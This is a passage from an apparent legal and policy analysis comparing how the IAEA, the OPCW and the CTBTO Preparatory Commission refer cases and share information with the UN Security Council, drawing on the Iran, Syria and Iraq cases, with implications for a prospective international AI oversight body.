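### The Board's finding comes first

The IAEA has the strictest duty of the three, on paper, to report violations to the Security Council, but its Board can avoid that duty by not calling a breach non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a very small amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium without telling the Agency. The Board's chair recorded serious concern, but the Board made no finding of non-compliance and did not report the case to the Security Council.

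Much more was at stake in Iran's first case. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had concealed enrichment and other nuclear work for many years. The Board deplored this but made no finding, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and a finding would have sent the case to the Security Council. It found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, relying on the 2003 report, and referred the case on 4 February 2006. (The IAEA lists both resolutions on its website.) The Board had known the main facts for almost two years before the finding, but by then the talks were failing and Iran had resumed converting uranium.

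Since 1991 the Board has reported six states to the Security Council:

- Iraq, in July 1991, after inspectors uncovered a secret enrichment programme in the wake of the Gulf War. The Council condemned Iraq the next month.
- Romania, in June 1992, for separating a tiny amount of plutonium under Nicolae Ceaușescu. The new government had itself asked the IAEA to look, and the Board reported the case for information only.
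- North Korea, in April 1993, after it refused inspectors access to two sites, and again in February 2003, after it had expelled them. The Council urged it to comply in 1993 and did nothing in 2003. Sanctions came only in 2006, after missile and nuclear tests.
- Libya, in March 2004, after it had given up its weapons programme. The Board again reported for information and praised Libya's cooperation.
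- Iran, in February 2006 and September 2026.
- Syria, in June 2011, for secretly building what was very likely a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. The Council discussed the case and took no action.

The referrals of Romania and Libya were formalities. In the other cases, Russia's and China's votes on the Board have been a fair guide to what the Council would do, though there are too few cases to conclude much. Both countries voted to refer Iran in 2006, and the Council later imposed sanctions. They voted against referring Syria in 2011, and the Council did nothing. North Korea fits less well, because no Board member voted against referring it in 2003 and the Council still did not act.

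### Iran, from June 2025 to October 2026

The Board made its second finding against Iran on 12 June 2025. According to its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Inspectors had found particles of processed uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran had never given a technically credible explanation for them. The Agency had concluded that the three sites were part of a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018. The Agency did not know where that material or equipment had gone.

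The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, diplomats told AFP (*UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025).

The resolution met both conditions in Article III of the relationship agreement. The Board found that Iran's failures amounted to non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute, and that the Director General's inability to give assurances about the programme raised questions within the competence of the Security Council. But it put off telling the Council, saying it would "address the timing and content" of the report and the notification later, much as it had in 2005. Neither the Statute nor the relationship agreement sets a deadline.

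Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost access to the bombed sites. They also lost track of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which the Agency had estimated at 440.9 kilograms just before the strikes, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026.

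Meanwhile the Board kept postponing its report. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the referral's four sponsors (France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States) published by the UK government, lists September 2025, November 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 as occasions when the Board could have reported Iran but did not. In June 2026 the Board adopted a resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. In it, the Board recalled the previous year's finding, regretted that Iran had done nothing to remedy it, and said it was ready to decide when to report.

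The sponsors described the report to the Council as a "mandatory obligation". Speaking for the same four governments, Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, credited the Board with "patience and prudence" for postponing it for more than a year. The Board could put off this duty for fifteen months and be praised for it, so the duty leaves the timing almost entirely to the Board. Waiting has some legal support. Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which covers cases where the IAEA cannot verify that a state has not diverted material, provides that the Board "may" report to the Council, and that it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Statute's "shall" is in tension with the safeguards agreement's "may", and the Board relied on both texts in its resolution.

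On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) noted that this was the first time in 20 years that the Board had done so. The resolution, as quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), asked the Director General to send it and the earlier resolutions to every IAEA member state, the Security Council and the General Assembly. IntelliNews reported that the latest inspection report went with them. The EU's statement to the Board, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, called the referral "a procedural step" that the Statute required.

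The Board made the finding behind the referral in its resolution of 12 June 2025, and its resolutions of November 2025 and June 2026 both refer back to it by date. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding a year too late, to June 2026, and presents it as a response to Iran's refusal to let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

Iran's foreign ministry spokesperson, Esmaeil Baghaei, said there was no basis for a referral because Iran had complied, and the supposed violations resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. But the Board's finding of non-compliance predates June 2026. The Board adopted it the day before the first strikes, because of uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain since 2019. Baghaei's argument works better against the complaints that the Board added later, about access to sites that had since been bombed.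 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that safe access to those sites was "materially impossible". The sponsors replied that the Agency itself saw no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out.

On the day of the vote, Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicizing a technical matter. The legal objection is hard to reconcile with the Statute, which requires the Board to report any non-compliance it has found. The objection holds only if the finding itself was wrong, and no body can hear an appeal against the finding. Iran's safeguards agreement sends most disputes to arbitration, but it excludes a Board finding under Article 19 and any action the Board takes as a result.

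Russia and China had a separate objection, which was to the Security Council dealing with Iran's nuclear programme at all. The nuclear deal of 2015 had suspended six earlier Council resolutions on Iran, and these came back into force in September 2025 under a procedure known as snapback. Russia and China do not accept that the resolutions are back in force. In their view, Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, expired on 18 October 2025, and the Council's business with Iran's nuclear programme ended with it. In July 2026, two months before the referral, Russia urged Council members to vote against putting the subject on the agenda, and China supported Russia, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. China also wanted the Secretary-General to stop submitting reports on the subject.

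The Council therefore received the Board's referral while its members were disputing whether it had any right to discuss Iran. Its sanctions committee was paralyzed when the referral was made, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). On 17 September, eight days after the Board's vote, Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended a panel of experts monitoring the restored sanctions. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The panel's mandate was due to run out on 26 September. The draft was about enforcing older resolutions, not the referral, but the vetoes were a clear enough sign that new sanctions would be vetoed too.

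The General Assembly took up the veto on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The Assembly has met automatically after every veto since 2022, which lets states complain but does not revive the draft.

The Council met to discuss the referral on 27 October, nearly seven weeks after the Board's vote. Russia rejected the meeting's legality, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The meeting went ahead because no permanent member can veto the agenda. Rafael Grossi asked Iran to let his inspectors back in "without any further delay". He also said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired its damaged facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief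 urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that the referral was widely seen as symbolic because Russia and China could veto any sanctions.

The Council also learned very little from the referral. In Resolution 2231 of 2015, it had asked the Director General to report to the Board and "in parallel" to the Council (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The Board renewed this arrangement in November 2025, and the inspection report of June 2026 went to both bodies at once (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026, opening paragraph). The sponsors acknowledged in September that their colleagues in New York were already receiving these reports. The referral added the Board's formal judgment that Iran had broken its obligations.

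### The same vote under the OPCW's rule

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the Board decides most questions by a majority of members present and voting, so abstentions do not count. Twenty-six members voted for or against the September referral, so it needed 14 votes, and it received 23. *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington research group FDD, gave the requirement as two-thirds of the 35-nation Board. That would be 24 votes, and the resolution would have failed.

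The rule in the brief is very close to the OPCW's. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. Had the IAEA's Board used this rule, the referral would have fallen one vote short, because the eight states that abstained and the one that did not vote would have counted against it along with Russia, China and Niger.

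The table applies the same test to the Board's other contested votes on reporting a state.

| Board resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Two-thirds of all 35 members (24 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28 | 2 | 4 | Passes |
| North Korea, February 2003 | 31 | 0 | 2 | Passes |
| Iran, finding, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Fails |
| Iran, referral, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Passes |
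| Syria, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | Fails |
| Iran, finding, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Fails |
| Iran, finding recalled, June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Fails |
| Iran, referral, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Fails |

Under the stricter rule, the June 2025 finding against Iran would have fallen five votes short, so the second Iran case would never have reached a referral vote. The Board would have made no finding against Syria either. It would have had to keep quiet about violations its inspectors had documented, which seems worse than the embarrassment of reporting them to a Security Council that doesn't act. Still, the rule might have saved the Board from wasting some of its authority, since neither the Syrian case nor the latest Iranian one had the support it needed in the Council.

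One weakness of the comparison is that states that abstained knew that abstaining would not block anything. Under another rule, some of them might have voted yes or asked for changes to the text. The OPCW's experience suggests that a determined majority can adapt. In November 2016 its Executive Council condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and ordered extra inspections there, with 28 of its 41 members voting in favour, exactly the number required.

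### How Syria's chemical weapons reached the Council

The OPCW does not appear to have used either of its referral clauses to open a case at the Security Council. After Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Britain itself took its accusation against Russia to the Council and asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical had been used. Syria, by far the largest case in the OPCW's history, also reached the Council by other routes.

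Syria was not a party to the Convention when reports of chemical attacks began, so the OPCW had no jurisdiction. In March 2013 the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, ordered an investigation on his own authority, and OPCW inspectors took part. Under Article II(2)(c) of the relationship agreement, the OPCW places its resources at the Secretary-General's disposal, if he asks, when someone alleges chemical weapons use in a state outside the Convention. In September the team confirmed that sarin had killed people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and Ban gave its report to the Council and the Assembly.

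Syria then agreed, under threat of American air strikes, to join the Convention and give up its weapons. On 27 September 2013 the Executive Council adopted a timetable for destroying them, and within hours the Security Council made the timetable binding in resolution 2118. The resolution also asked the OPCW's Director-General to report to the Security Council every month through the Secretary-General. From then on the Security Council received regular information about Syria without anyone at the OPCW having to judge a case to be of particular gravity. After an OPCW fact-finding mission concluded that attackers had used chlorine, the Executive Council agreed in February 2015 that the mission's reports should go to the Security Council with the monthly ones.

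The fact-finding mission could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. Over the next two years the investigation blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for others. Russia disputed the findings and vetoed the investigation's renewal, and it ended in 2017.

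The OPCW's members then restored investigations into who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, this time without the Security Council. At a special session in June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify those responsible and report to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. Russia voted against but had no veto. In its first report, in April 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote.

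Lawyers could dispute whether any of these later decisions counted as a referral under the two clauses. By then it hardly mattered, because the Security Council had been receiving monthly reports for more than seven years and Russia was blocking any response to them.

### What follows for an AI body

The Board waited fifteen months to report its finding against Iran to the Security Council, and supporters of a close tie could cite that delay. It kept no important facts from the Council, though, because the Council had asked for the Director General's reports and had them throughout. The joint investigation in Syria is a more serious problem for this view. One permanent member disliked the investigation's conclusions and ended it, but could not stop the OPCW from setting up a replacement. A close tie looks better in September 2013, when the great powers agreed and the Council could bind Syria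 immediately.

The limited tie works best when a body has to reach an unwelcome conclusion about a state with powerful friends. Russia and China voted against the IAEA Board's findings on Iran and lost. An AI body with the IAEA's voting rule could also make a finding over such opposition, and with the OPCW's rule it would need many more governments to vote in favour. But no case so far has been as hard as the ones an AI body would face. The IAEA has never found a permanent member of the Security Council in non-compliance, and the OPCW made no such finding against Russia over Salisbury. Many governments that abstain on Iran would probably be even more reluctant to vote on whether an American or Chinese company had trained a forbidden model.

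The 2006 referral led to sanctions that every UN member had to apply, including states that would never have joined a Western coalition. That counts in favor of a tie to the UN, though opponents can fairly reply that the 2026 referral has so far produced only a meeting and an appeal.

Their better argument is that an automatic duty to report can make member states reluctant to say that a violation has happened at all. Between 2003 and 2005 the IAEA's Board avoided the word "non-compliance" partly because using it would have sent Iran to the Council in the middle of negotiations. The Board later adopted the practice of making the finding first and choosing the date of the referral afterwards. This reduces the problem but allows an open-ended delay, and an AI body might not be able to wait fifteen months.

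## What information the United Nations can demand

The Security Council can ask the inspecting body directly what its inspectors know, without needing a referral. All three agreements oblige the body to respond. Each also has a clause protecting confidential information, and it takes careful reading to tell whether that clause or the duty to respond takes precedence.

### How the clauses fit together

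Article VI of the IAEA's agreement with the UN calls for the "fullest and promptest exchange" of information, but it covers only "appropriate" information, and the Agency has to supply special studies only as far as its Statute and practical limits allow. Article IX is stricter. If the Security Council asks, the Agency must give it whatever information and assistance it requires to maintain or restore international peace and security.

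Article II lets the Agency withhold information if, "in its judgement", providing it would violate the confidence of a member state or anyone else who supplied it. But in the text the IAEA published, this protection is "subject to the provisions of Article IX". The Agency can therefore cite confidentiality to refuse a request from the General Assembly or the Secretary-General, but apparently not one from the Security Council.

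The OPCW's agreement gives the General Assembly the same right as the Council to request information. Under Article II(3), however, the OPCW has to answer only "within its competence and in accordance with the provisions of the Convention". The Convention's confidentiality annex allows the OPCW to release confidential information only through procedures its members have approved, or with the consent of the state concerned. In the text that the UN General Assembly approved, Article XIII protects secrets except where Article II(3) requires disclosure, which it does only where the Convention permits it. Since disclosure depends on the Convention, the OPCW has better grounds than the IAEA for refusing a request.

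Article II(3) of the Preparatory Commission's agreement is similar but lets "the United Nations" request information, without specifying which organ. The agreement is also the only one of the three that explicitly requires the UN to keep confidential information confidential.

| | IAEA | OPCW | Preparatory Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can require information | Security Council | Security Council or General Assembly | The United Nations |
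| Limit on the duty | What the Council requires for international peace and security | The OPCW's competence and the Convention | The Commission's competence and the test-ban treaty |
| UN's duty to protect what it receives | None stated | "Appropriate protection" under the UN's own rules | Must preserve confidentiality |
| Information for the International Court of Justice | Subject to the Agency's arrangements for protecting secrets | Subject to the Convention's confidentiality annex and OPCW policy | Subject to the Commission's arrangements for protecting secrets |

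The Commission's agreement also appears to contain a drafting error. Article VII makes the supply of special studies and information subject to conditions in Article XII, which is about costs, although Article XIII, on confidentiality, seems a more natural source of such conditions. But the drafters may have intended to cite Article XII, because studies cost money and Article XI, as published by the United Nations, also cites it when dealing with financial studies.

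The Commission can withhold confidential information from a study under Article VII whichever article the drafters had in mind, because Article XIII applies to the whole agreement. A UN official seeking confidential information would do better to cite Article II(3), which takes precedence over Article XIII.

### Whether a request overrides a promise of secrecy

The IAEA has made promises to the United Nations and to Iran that are hard to reconcile. Article 5 of Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, forbids the Agency to communicate what it learns through safeguards to "any State, organization or person". The article makes exceptions for the Board and for staff who need the information, but not for the United Nations. If the Security Council asked for the layout of an Iranian enrichment plant, the Agency would be obliged both to answer the Council and to keep the layout confidential.

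The argument for the Council rests mostly on the words "subject to" in Article II, which would have no purpose if the Agency could still refuse the Council on grounds of confidentiality. The drafters also let the Agency protect secrets when it supplies information to the International Court of Justice but included no such exception in Article IX, which suggests they left it out deliberately. The Statute gives some support too. Its Article III, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), contains the same duty to notify the Council as the relationship agreement, and its Article VII makes the ban on staff disclosing secrets "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency". Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' obligations under the Charter also prevail over those under their other treaties.

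Iran could argue that it is not a party to the Agency's agreement with the UN, and that two organizations cannot normally agree to cancel a promise that one of them made to someone else. Article 103 is addressed to UN members, and the Agency is not one. A request also has less force than a binding decision. In resolution 2231, on the Iran nuclear deal, the Council reminds states that they must carry out its decisions, but it only "requests" the Director General to verify Iran's commitments (text from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). The Agency could also answer a request with only totals and conclusions, arguing that the Council does not need engineering drawings to keep the peace.

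Each argument seems right about a different agreement. The UN could fairly accuse the Agency of breaking their agreement if it refused the Council, and Iran could fairly accuse it of breaking the safeguards agreement if it complied. A binding decision under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace, would largely solve the problem, since Iran would then have to accept the disclosure. No court has ruled on the question, and the Agency probably cannot put it to the International Court of Justice, because Article X excludes questions about its relations with the UN.

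Iran argued its side in a letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). It relied on Article 5 and on Article VII of the Statute, though an ellipsis in its quotation removed the words "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency". The letter keeps those words when it quotes a General Conference resolution containing the same rule. Iran accepted that the Agency had to give the Council regular updates on the nuclear deal, but it complained that it did not know how the Agency sent them and asked for a secure channel. It wanted roughly the same promise of confidentiality from the UN that the Preparatory Commission had obtained in 2000.

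### What the Council received about Iraq and Iran

After the Gulf War the Council could demand information from Iraq without relying on Article IX. In resolution 687 of April 1991, it told the IAEA to submit a plan for monitoring Iraq within 120 days for the Council's approval. The plan was to include an inventory of all nuclear material in Iraq subject to the Agency's verification. The IAEA set up an Action Team for the work twelve days after the resolution, and the Council approved the plan that October, acting under Chapter VII. According to a United Nations document on the plan, Iraq had to declare its nuclear material, facilities, equipment and programmes, and even its isotopes for medicine and farming. Any secrecy Iraq had under its safeguards agreement no longer kept this information from the Council.

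The reports went through the Secretary-General. In October 1997, for example, IAEA Director General Hans Blix sent him the *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997) and asked him to pass it to the Council's president. The report covered six months of monitoring and summarized all the Agency's work in Iraq since 1991.

These reports were fairly short. According to a paper that the IAEA circulated in 1997, apparently written by Iraqi officials, the Council had received ten reports totalling 128 pages, excluding annexes. Inspectors had by then spent 5,057 working days in Iraq, excluding long-term monitoring, so the Council got about one page for every forty days of inspection. It could also read reports on individual inspections, which the Secretary-General circulated as Council documents.

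The Council had more trouble with secrets that came from Iraq itself. In December 2002 Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members, all nuclear powers, received the full text. The ten elected members received a much shorter version without the passages that might help someone build a weapon. Syria, then an elected member, objected. A body that can demand any information may still not want all its members to read it, and an AI body would have the same problem if its files described how to build a dangerous model.

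Iran consented to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which the IAEA reported to the Security Council in parallel with its own Board of Governors. The reports continued on that basis for ten years, though their contents were often unwelcome to Iran. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued to both bodies that May, described how the Agency had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production and uranium stocks after its monitoring equipment was removed.

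The Agency has kept reporting to the Council since October 2025, when, in Iran's view, resolution 2231 expired. This is the closest thing so far to a test of the legal question, but it is a weak one because the Agency thinks the Council's request still stands and the reports soon become public anyway.

Some of the information the Security Council receives is not confidential. While Israel and the United States were bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA's Director General sent the agency's Board and the Council updates on the damage. According to the IAEA, he based them on satellite images that anyone could buy.

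### Iran's complaints about leaks

Iran's main grievance is that the press publishes the Agency's confidential reports. In September 2005 it complained that Western media always did so before the Board met, and asked the Agency to bear in mind the threat of armed attack on Iranian facilities. It protested again in July 2013, arguing in the IAEA's *Communication Dated 10 July 2013 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2013) that all information collected during inspections should count as confidential.

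In December 2020, after Reuters had quoted a confidential report on Iran's plans, Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Kazem Gharibabadi, threatened legal action. According to Tasnim's *Iran Pledges Legal Action on Leakage of IAEA Confidential Report* (2020), he pointed out that the Agency posts its reports on an internal website for member states. In a letter two months later, he said the site had more than 1,000 users, including people who had left their countries' missions but still had active accounts. With that many readers, it would be surprising if the reports did not leak. Among many other complaints in the letter, he accused the Security Council of releasing reports before the Board had agreed to it.

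Leaks usually bring publication forward by only about a week. The Board lifted the restrictions on the Agency's reports of 3 September and 12 November 2025 eight days after each was dated. Iran objects to this official release too, and here its legal argument is stronger. Article 5 of its safeguards agreement allows "summarized information" on nuclear material to be published if the states directly concerned agree. The November report gave Iran's uranium stocks at each level of enrichment to a tenth of a kilogram, which is arguably too detailed to count as a summary.

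After the first war, Iran's accusations became much more serious. In April 2026 the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, protested to the Secretary-General and the Council that Rafael Grossi had disclosed sensitive safeguards information in media interviews. He wrote in the letter, published by Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), that the Agency might be legally responsible if such disclosures helped anyone attack Iranian facilities. In November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

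Grossi has called the claim that his Agency helped Israel choose its targets "lies". According to The Jerusalem Post, he said five months after the June 2025 attacks that the sites, and much of what went on inside them, were publicly well known. His argument is convincing about where the plants were, but less so about what went on inside them. But Israel is a member of the IAEA, and every member state can read the Agency's reports, so it would not have needed a secret channel to learn what was in them.

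The Agency has been careless at least once. After an inspection of the Fordow enrichment plant on 14 May 2025, two inspectors took pages describing the plant's interior to Vienna instead of leaving them in the Agency's on-site workplace. The Agency returned the pages twelve days later and expressed regret, but maintained that nothing in them compromised the plant's security. In August, after the United States had bombed the plant, Iran objected to the two inspectors' continued work there. The Agency called the decision unjustified, saying there had been no breach of confidentiality.

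The Agency, for its part, said in a confidential report of May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents. This is public because Reuters saw the report, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*.

The leaks have continued. On 13 November 2026 the Agency circulated another confidential report to member states, and the Associated Press quoted it the same day in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The article also covered a letter in which Iran urged the Agency to keep its activities confidential. Two days later Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry spokesperson, called the repeated early leaks a structural and intentional flaw in the Agency's management and blamed American and European pressure, according to *US & European Influence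 Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He was right that the reports leak, but this doesn't show that anyone at the Agency intends it, since a member state's delegation with access to a report could pass it to a journalist.

### What the OPCW shared about Syria

The OPCW sorts its confidential documents into three classes (Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected), and much of its material on Syria was classified this way. Its monthly reports to the Security Council covered progress, such as how much of the stockpile had left the country. Later reports also gave the number of unresolved questions about Syria's declaration. The OPCW sent its detailed assessments of that declaration to its own members as classified documents. The Council therefore knew that Syria's account had gaps but did not necessarily see the evidence for each one.

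The joint UN-OPCW investigation needed more than this, so in resolution 2235 of 2015 the Security Council asked the OPCW's fact-finding mission to give the investigators full access to its evidence, including medical records and interview recordings. The investigators published their conclusions but withheld the names of people who had witnessed chemical attacks. This was a sensible compromise, because the witnesses had more to fear from disclosure than the Syrian government did.

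In 2016, the General Assembly set up a body to collect evidence for future prosecutions of crimes in Syria. In June 2018, the OPCW's Conference decided that OPCW staff should preserve information and provide it to that body and to other UN investigators. Because the OPCW's members authorized the sharing themselves, nobody had to test the limits of the Assembly's right to request information.

In the worst leak of the Syrian case, internal documents about the 2018 attack in Douma appeared online in 2019. The leak was unrelated to the UN's right to information. Critics used the documents to dispute the OPCW's conclusion that chlorine had probably been used. In January 2020 Russia arranged for a former inspector to address an informal meeting of Security Council members. The next month, investigators appointed by the OPCW's Director-General reported that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality.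 The OPCW at least has a procedure for such disputes, with a commission that can hear a state's complaint. In its 2021 letter, Iran asked the IAEA to consider a similar arrangement.

### Who receives the test-monitoring data

The Preparatory Commission's data centre in Vienna gives signatory states its raw measurements and analysis through national centres and a secure website. The UN is not a signatory and does not routinely receive this data. After each North Korean nuclear test, the signatories received the Commission's first estimates of place, time and magnitude within hours, and UN officials could read the main results in its public statements.

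The UN could ask for more under Article II(3), but has had little reason to. In resolution 2310 of 2016, the Security Council invited the Commission's staff to report to the signatories, not to the Council, on states' contributions to the monitoring system. Regular transmission to the Council would also be awkward, because Pakistan, which has held an elected seat since January 2025, would receive data that it cannot have as a non-signatory.

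The Commission has shared data more freely when lives were at stake. It supplies seismic and ocean data to tsunami warning centres, a practice that began after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. During the Fukushima accident of 2011, it shared radiation measurements with the IAEA and the World Health Organization. Its members agreed to these arrangements because they did not concern any state's weapons.

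A state can switch off its monitoring stations if it dislikes what they might reveal. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site near Nyonoksa, several Russian radiation-monitoring stations stopped sending data to the CTBTO in Vienna. Russia answered that supplying the data was voluntary, which is hard to refute while the treaty is not in force. A clause about sharing information with the UN can't help if the CTBTO never receives the information.

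### Whether disclosure has cost the bodies trust

Duties to inform the UN explain little of the distrust between these bodies and the states they inspect. Iraq and Syria hid weapons work before the Council received any reports on it. Iran complained about leaks in 2005 and 2013 but still accepted much more intrusive inspections under the 2015 deal. Iran applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, from January 2016 to February 2021, while the Agency reported regularly to the Council. By the time Iran stopped, the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions.

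The same is mostly true of Iran's latest break with the Agency. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, days after the bombing ended. In November 2026 it told the Agency that talks on inspections could not resume while President Trump was threatening further attacks, and it raised confidentiality as a separate concern.

Still, Iran has more reason to guard information than it had in 2005, when it could only warn of an armed attack. It has since been attacked twice, and a government in that position will probably tell inspectors less, whether or not the Agency is to blame. Grossi seemed to recognize this in late 2025, when he left room to negotiate how and when his inspectors would see the 60% enriched uranium, partly to satisfy Iran's concerns about secrecy. Restricting what the Council receives would do little to reassure Iran, because the same reports go to every member of the Agency.

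The most damaging breach of trust on this subject was probably the reported American use of UNSCOM for spying. If the reports were right, information leaked from the inspectors to one member state's intelligence services, and the Council's power to demand information played no part.

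## What attendance and agenda rights are worth

The three agreements also let the bodies put their case directly to the United Nations by attending meetings, proposing agenda items and circulating written statements. These rights are weakest at the Security Council, where the head of a verification body may speak only by invitation.

### What the clauses allow

The table compares the texts published by the IAEA, the UN General Assembly and the United Nations.

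| | IAEA (Articles VII, VIII) | OPCW (Articles V, VI) | Preparatory Commission (Articles III, VI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General at the body's main meetings | May take part, no vote | May take part, no vote | May take part, no vote |
| Executive head at the General Assembly | May attend plenary meetings "for the purposes of consultation" and take part in committees, no vote | Same | Same |
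| Executive head at the Economic and Social Council | May take part, no vote | May attend and take part, no vote | By invitation |
| Executive head at the Security Council | By invitation | By invitation, and "as duly mandated by the Executive Council" | By invitation |
| Items the UN proposes to the body | Director General must put them on the provisional agenda | Director-General brings them to the relevant organ's attention | Executive Secretary brings them to the Commission's attention |
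| Items the body proposes to the UN | Secretary-General brings them to the relevant organ's attention | Same | Same |
| Written statements | Each side must distribute the other's | Same | Same |

The Security Council can hear an executive head without any of these agreements. Rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure lets it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, which could include the head of an AI company. When Rafael Grossi of the IAEA spoke on 6 September 2022, the Council's president invited him under that rule, according to the UN Security Council's official record.

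Council members usually agree on the list of speakers beforehand. If they cannot agree, they vote, and an invitation needs nine of the fifteen votes, with no veto. Any Council member can also ask the president for a meeting, but an executive head has to find a member willing to ask.

The agenda clauses favour the UN, at least at the IAEA. If the UN proposes an item for the Board of Governors, the Director General has to put it on the provisional agenda. A majority of the Board could presumably still remove it when adopting the final agenda, but would have to do so openly. The clause does not specify who may propose an item on the UN's behalf, which would matter if the Secretary-General and the Security Council disagreed. At the OPCW and the Commission, the executive head only has to pass the proposal on, in line with that body's rules of procedure. None of the three bodies can put an item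 on a UN agenda. The Secretary-General passes their proposals to the UN organ concerned, which decides what to do with them.

The right to circulate written statements is less prominent but probably more useful, since it can be used without an invitation or a vote. If the IAEA presents a statement for the Security Council, the UN Secretariat has to send it to all fifteen members, though they don't have to read it.

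### The mandate the OPCW's head needs

The OPCW's Director-General needs a mandate from the Executive Council to brief the Security Council in person, as he does for written reports. The IAEA's Director General needs no such mandate, but Article VII of the Statute puts him under the Board's authority and control, so the Board could presumably order him not to attend.

The two arrangements differ most when member states disagree. If the IAEA's Board cannot agree on an instruction, the Director General is still free to accept the Security Council's invitation, whereas the OPCW's Director-General has no permission to inform the Security Council unless the Executive Council agrees on a mandate. If members treated that mandate as a matter of substance, 14 of the 41 could block it by abstaining.

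In the Syrian case, the condition seems to have been less restrictive than this, because the Security Council was already receiving the OPCW's monthly reports. The Secretary-General forwarded the 129th in June 2024 (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, 2024). A Director-General who repeats in person what he has already reported in writing can fairly claim a mandate. A new case with no reports under way would be a harder test of the clause.

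### Grossi and the Zaporizhzhia plant

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022. Grossi briefed the Security Council that day at a meeting requested by Britain, Albania, France, Ireland and others, according to *Ukraine* (2022) by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council. After shelling hit the plant in August, Russia called the next meeting and asked for Grossi to brief, according to World Nuclear News' *In quotes*. Both sides in the war evidently thought his testimony would help them.

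At that meeting, on 11 August, Grossi asked for access. He told the Council that the IAEA had been ready to send a mission since June, but that political and other obstacles had prevented it. Russia and Ukraine were giving him often contradictory information, which he could not check without people at the plant. The United Nations' *Situation at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant 'Very Alarming'* records that many members backed a mission. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, blamed Ukraine and its Western supporters for the delay.

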